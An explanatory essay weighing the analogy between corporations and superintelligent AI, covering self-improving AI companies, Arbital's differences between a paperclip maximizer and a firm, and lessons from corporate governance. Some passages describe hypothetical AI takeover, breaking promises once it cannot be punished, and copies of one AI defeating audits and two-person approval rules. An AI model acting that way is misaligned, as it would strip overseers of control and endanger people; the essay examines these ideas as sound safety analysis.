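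The LessWrong user sbenthall disagrees in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, arguing that organisations improve their thinking when they buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research. In the comments, sbenthall gave the example of a software company whose developers improve the system they use to track bugs, including bugs in that system. Another commenter mentioned Eclipse, a programming tool that its developers use to write Eclipse itself. In both cases, improving the tool makes the next improvement easier.

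A critic replied that growth depends on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, before the process stops. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements keeps growing. The critic thought that k was well below 1 for companies and could be above 1 for an AI. The defender of the Eclipse example answered that some companies, and the economy as a whole, do grow exponentially. But they also grow by adding workers and capital and by adopting other people's inventions, so we can't infer k from their growth.

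Luke Muehlhauser, whose view sbenthall was criticising, had argued that a human brain has to fit inside a skull while an AI could fill a warehouse. sbenthall replied that companies already own warehouses full of computers. Muehlhauser responded that by "intelligence" he meant the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and he linked to a comment about diminishing returns, which cited an analysis of more than 23,000 listed companies where profit per employee fell as companies grew. That is weak evidence about intelligence, because a clever one-person business that hires a delivery driver may lower its profit per employee without becoming less clever.

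The disagreement narrowed to how far self-improvement can go. A company can give its human staff better tools and procedures, but they still have the brains they were born with. One commenter pointed out that a company could get around this limit by replacing people with machines, one task at a time.

### Companies whose work is done by AI

Miles left AI out of his comparison to keep it simple, but that is no longer a safe simplification for the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said it used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90%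 of its code* give different figures, but by either one, people write only a small part of the code.

OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

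Arbital's conclusion about self-improvement weakens most. Anthropic can't redesign its employees' brains, but it can retrain Claude, and it uses Claude extensively in the research that leads to better models. The Decoder reports a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace of progress. OpenAI's research intern still needs people to direct it, so it falls well short of that scenario.

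The conclusion about speed has changed less than the output figures suggest. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a gain in throughput, with OpenAI's agents producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still work less than twice as fast if other steps, such as running experiments and deciding what to try next, limit its pace.

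Companies may not always depend on people to choose what to try next. The Next Web describes an internal test at Anthropic of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A company that lets an AI make such choices is no longer limited to ideas its staff can recognise as good.

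The case for containability also weakens, because it depends on people understanding each part of a company's work. An engineer who reviews code written by Claude may understand it less well than if they had written it themselves, and the gap is likely to widen as the amount of code grows. An AI could also discover facts that none of its human colleagues know. Arbital's exception for secret knowledge would then apply even to people inside the company.

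Arbital's conclusions about efficiency hold for now. Claude scored 64% in the test of next steps, which suggests that human researchers still often saw a better option. They could not have done so if Claude were instrumentally efficient. Arbital's conclusion that corporations have ordinary human abilities, such as general intelligence and awareness of the wider world, also holds, because these companies still have human members.

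None of this makes older corporations a better guide to superintelligence. AI companies are gaining these abilities from the AI itself, but the track record people cite for the corporate analogy, good or bad, comes almost entirely from companies where humans did the thinking.

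## Corporate motives, outside checks and the reply to the analogy

The people who do a company's thinking also limit what it will try to do. Arbital accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have acted like psychopaths towards outsiders. But even a tobacco company consists entirely of people, who would object if it tried to turn them into paperclips. A board might conceivably manoeuvre itself into pressing a button that destroyed everyone, including the directors, but this would be very odd, because companies rarely act as one against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders.

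The members don't all pursue the same goals either. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution or because of other personal concerns, so the company often doesn't behave as if it were maximising anything. Arbital refers to coherence theorems, which show mathematically that any agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Neither people nor companies meet those conditions.

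One such condition is that preferences must not run in a circle, and a group can break it even when every member satisfies it. For example, suppose a board of three directors is deciding what to do with spare cash. Ana prefers expansion, then a dividend, then repaying debt. Ben prefers a dividend, then repaying debt, then expansion. Carla prefers repaying debt, then expansion, then a dividend. By two votes to one, the board prefers expansion to a dividend, a dividend to repaying debt, and repaying debt to expansion.

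Companies also pursue convergent instrumental strategies inconsistently. AI researchers use this term for steps that help with almost any goal, such as surviving, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Companies often fight to survive, but their executives sometimes respond lazily to competition. There are limits to what staff will do to save the firm, and the firm has no written-out utility function to protect.

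The point about self-destruction applies only to harms that would reach the people causing them soon enough for them to care. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer long after their own researchers had accepted it. No employee had to accept their own death, because the victims were mostly customers, who died decades later. The slow subjugation that Kuipers feared would work the same way if each generation of executives grew richer and died before the worst harm came.

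Wanting to live doesn't prevent accidents either. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky argued that even "faceless corporations" need a world to make their profits in, and that if anyone destroys the Earth, "it will probably be by mistake". The motives of a company's members therefore protect well against deliberate extermination but poorly against most of the harm companies do.

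### Rivals, regulators and prison

Companies also face others who can resist them. Arbital lists companies of the same size, larger alliances of companies, governments, public opinion and essential trading partners. All of these consist of people who think as fast as the company's own staff and at least as well. Much of the pressure falls on individuals, since a court can punish a chief executive whatever happens to the company's earnings.

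Arbital's example is a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. Invented numbers can show why this is a bad deal for whoever arranges it. Suppose the killing would add $1 billion to the company's value if it stayed secret, and the chance of discovery is one in five. An executive who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain $1 million if nobody found out. That is an expected gain of $800,000 against a one-in-five chance of life in prison, which is worthwhile only for someone who would accept life in prison for less than $4 million. The shareholders together have an expected gain of $800 million, and would gain on average unless discovery cost the company more than $4 billion.

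The murder could therefore benefit the company without benefiting anyone who would have to commit it. A paperclip maximizer with many copies would not have this problem, because the copy that took the risk would share the goal of the copies that benefited.

This check has limits. A founder who owned 20% of the company would gain $200 million from the same crime. Murder is also unusually easy to punish, because the law is clear and a particular person is responsible. When a harm is legal, or results from hundreds of small decisions, there may be nobody to prosecute, and shareholders mostly bear any fine.

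Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technology companies faced almost no outside controls, because the internet was almost entirely unregulated and Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny (legal action against monopolies) by not raising prices for consumers. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply published on Digitopoly the next day, argued that these companies met the usual criteria for monopoly in some markets and that the resulting scrutiny forced them to hold back. Antitrust scrutiny did lead to a ruling against Google, but only in 2024, when a US federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

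Governments are a useful comparison because no higher authority restrains them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that governments would never let a large company keep its own nuclear weapons, and suggests that some companies might keep them if they could. Governments built large stockpiles and apparently came close to using them many times, although the people in them presumably wanted to live as much as any company director does. This suggests that outside checks explain more of corporations' past behavior than the motives of the people inside them do.

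### How a paperclip maximizer would differ

Arbital lists several ways a paperclip maximizer could escape these limits. It calls them "potential" differences, and most depend on premises about future AI that the essay does not argue for.

| Difference | What Arbital supposes | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It thinks and acts faster than people or companies can react | A mind this capable could run much faster than a human one |
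| Copying and size | It can run as one huge brain or as many perfectly cooperative copies | A bigger brain would think better, and the copies would keep the same goal |
| Self-improvement | It gains far more than a company can from investing in its own thinking | Each improvement would make enough further ones possible |
| Lead over rivals | It turns a short lead into an overwhelming one, and overcomes a lack of resources | Progress depends mainly on thinking, and less on experiments or materials |
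| Motive | It wants to kill all opposition and turn everything into paperclips | Nothing about real AI, since the imaginary machine has this motive by definition |

The premise about copies is one of the easier ones to accept. People can already copy software, and a goal like making paperclips removes a common reason for conflict. Two copies of an employee who each wanted money for themselves would compete for it, but two machines with the goal of increasing the total number of paperclips would have no reason to compete. Copies of an AI whose goal referred to itself would compete as the employees would.

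The premise about a lead over rivals is harder to accept. In Arbital's example, the second-best AI project is two months behind the best. If the leading AI thought a thousand times faster than people, those two months would give it about 167 years of thinking. Companies get no such advantage. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* suggested that a present-day company, sent back to the 1950s with only 1950s technology, would quickly outmanoeuvre its competitors by using modern methods, but real companies develop such methods over decades, while their competitors do the same.

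But 167 years of thinking need not produce 167 years of progress, because many experiments can't be sped up by thinking. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that a feedback loop can run at very different rates, so showing that AI helps improve AI does not show that an explosion will follow. She also notes that money, allies and a reputation for honesty help in gaining power, and says she knows of no reason an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh them.

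Arbital gives examples of how intelligence might outweigh them. An AI could "crack protein folding" and use it to develop its own organisms or start building nanotechnology, or become superhumanly good at manipulating people. It could then stop cooperating. People and companies often keep their promises because they will meet again and the other side can retaliate, but an AI that can take its opponents apart for their atoms need not fear retaliation.

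In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Neither the program nor the company gained a decisive advantage, which shows that solving protein structure was not enough by itself to provide one. This doesn't refute Arbital, whose example also required the AI to design organisms. AlphaFold only predicts shapes and has no plans of its own, and DeepMind published its predictions for anyone to use.

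Grace doubts that many goals would make taking over the world worthwhile. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy enormous amounts from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy. The paperclip maximizer thought experiment isn't evidence either way, because its inventors chose the AI's motive.

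### Five accusations of bad reasoning

Arbital says that several uses of the corporate analogy are fallacies, but it names the fallacies without explaining them.

It is the *continuum fallacy* to argue that because corporations are already somewhat superintelligent, an AI superintelligence would just be more of the same. A scalding bath is dangerous in a way a warm one isn't, even though no exact temperature separates them.

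The *noncentral fallacy* is reacting to an untypical member of a category as if it were a typical one. Martin Luther King was technically a criminal because he broke the law, but people's feelings about criminals come from thinking of thieves and murderers. Arbital argues that the slogan "corporations are superintelligences!" commits this fallacy, because it uses a word for a vastly superior mind to describe an organisation that often makes obvious mistakes.

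*Reference class tennis* is a dispute in which each side predicts the future from whichever group of past cases suits it. For example, one person compares AI to corporations, which people have mostly kept under control, while another compares it to the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. The dispute can continue indefinitely unless they discuss which similarities matter.

Arbital accuses people who say that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations of arguing "precedented, therefore harmless." This is a version of what it calls the harmless supernova fallacy, reasoning so loose that it would show even an exploding star to be safe. For example, hydrogen bombs also release energy by fusing light elements, and governments have so far managed to live with them, but it doesn't follow that governments could manage a supernova.

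*Derailing* means changing the subject, as when someone answers a warning about AI by saying that corporations are the real danger, without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

Some of these accusations fail if someone disputes the differences in the table. Arbital makes the charges of noncentral fallacy and reference class tennis conditional on accepting that the differences matter to the question at hand. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, alongside many equally capable rivals, can reply that corporations are a good reference class. The charge of "precedented, therefore harmless" also weakens, because precedent is evidence when the new case resembles the old one. Defending any of these three charges therefore means arguing about speed, copying and self-improvement.

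The continuum fallacy is a fallacy whatever AI turns out to be like, though an argument that commits it can still have a true conclusion. The charge of derailing depends on what the conversation was about and whether the speaker has given reasons to dismiss the danger from AI, not on how superintelligences differ from corporations. The more closely superintelligences resemble corporations, the harder it is to say that only corporations are dangerous.

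### Was Chiang writing about AI?

Chiang began his essay with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thought corporations lack it too, because capitalism doesn't reward the people running them for using their own insight. In his view, technologists who fear AI have imagined a monster that behaves like their own companies. He found it ironic that people wanted to make AI "friendly" when society had done nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good.

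In his reply on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted part of the comparison. Corporations and superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, he wrote, so both could know what people value without having a reason to act on it. But he objected to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he noted, but nobody thought this bears on whether black holes exist. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the fear of AI before technology billionaires took it up, so it did not start in Silicon Valley.

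The commenter komponisto objected that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". The original essay mostly supports this reading, because it ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. But Chiang also wrote that AI doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat. He attributed those fears to technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. Alexander's reply rebuts that part, because a psychological explanation of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false.

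Another commenter answered the point about insight more directly than Alexander did, arguing that an AI could fully understand that its makers had wanted something else and still not care, just as people don't care that they leave fewer descendants than evolution would favour.

The charge of derailing only partly fits Chiang's 2017 essay, since the essay was mainly about capitalism. It fits his later work less well, because someone who has argued against an intelligence explosion can fairly move on to corporations. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang went on to argue that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

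The two worries also overlap. Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes Chiang asking how to stop AI from helping corporations do harm. One of Alexander's commenters had argued that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so making companies less single-minded would also make AI safer.

Yudkowsky had made the derailing charge more bluntly a few years before the Arbital essay, in the comments on *The UFAI among us*. He said that people "of a certain political bent" who called corporations superintelligences were diverting effort from a badly neglected risk to "yet more tugging on the same old rope". He found it odd that they didn't say the same about governments and religions.

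One commenter replied that people may just focus on whatever seems to affect their lives. Another was surprised that Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between corporations and those other institutions, and thought corporations were a great example of an optimiser that is neither biological nor software. Someone else in the discussion had recently planned an article called "Religions as UFAI". Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason to work on AI instead of corporate reform, but it isn't relevant to whether corporations resemble AI.

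### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Grace's article, published by AI Impacts in 2022, contains a more serious challenge. She summarised the usual case for AI risk as three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then replaced "AI systems" with "corporations" and found that most of the argument still worked. Corporations profit from pursuing goals. A company that only maximises revenue may do well for a while before it becomes powerful enough to cause blatant harm, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity, so the argument seems to prove too much.

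Grace expected people to reply that corporations are made of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She wrote that the original argument would then have to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

This demand is reasonable, and the Arbital essay had already partly met it. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each one includes only a small share of humanity, and its members want different things and are hard to coordinate. They also changed the argument for AI risk. They argued that people will keep building stronger systems until one can take over, rather than asking whether a slightly superhuman AI could. They accept that economic competition could have very bad results in the long run, but expect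 this to happen far more slowly than AI improves.

With that change, the argument no longer counts against corporations. But it now depends on AI's capabilities growing faster than people's ability to control it, and critics can dispute that premise without mentioning corporations.

### Learning from how companies are governed

None of the five accusations applies to people who study corporations to learn how to control AI, the audience for whom Robert Miles made his video. Shareholders, much like AI designers, want a capable agent to serve their interests but can't watch or understand everything it does. Many companies therefore pay executives partly in shares, which gives the executives a reason to push up the price just before they sell. An AI designer who rewards a measurable stand-in for what they want can expect similar trouble.

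The differences between corporations and AI help to show which methods of control might carry over. The threat of prison works on executives because each has only one life and doesn't want to spend it in prison. It would do little to deter an AI that had many copies and cared only about paperclips. Outside audits depend less on human nature, as does the common rule that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. But that rule would fail if two copies of an AI with the same goal filled the two roles.

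The failures of corporate governance may be more informative than its successes. A method that controls a slow organisation made of people might not control a faster, more capable AI, but a method that fails on the organisation will probably fail on the AI too. If lawmakers struggle to write rules that make companies serve the public, even though the people in those companies share most of the public's values, AI designers should expect to find it hard to specify goals.

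A commenter on Digitopoly disagreed, saying that a failure to control companies run by humans need not mean that making AI ethical is difficult. The objection has some merit, because AI developers can retrain a model and can test copies of it thousands of times before they release it, which no regulator can do with a company.
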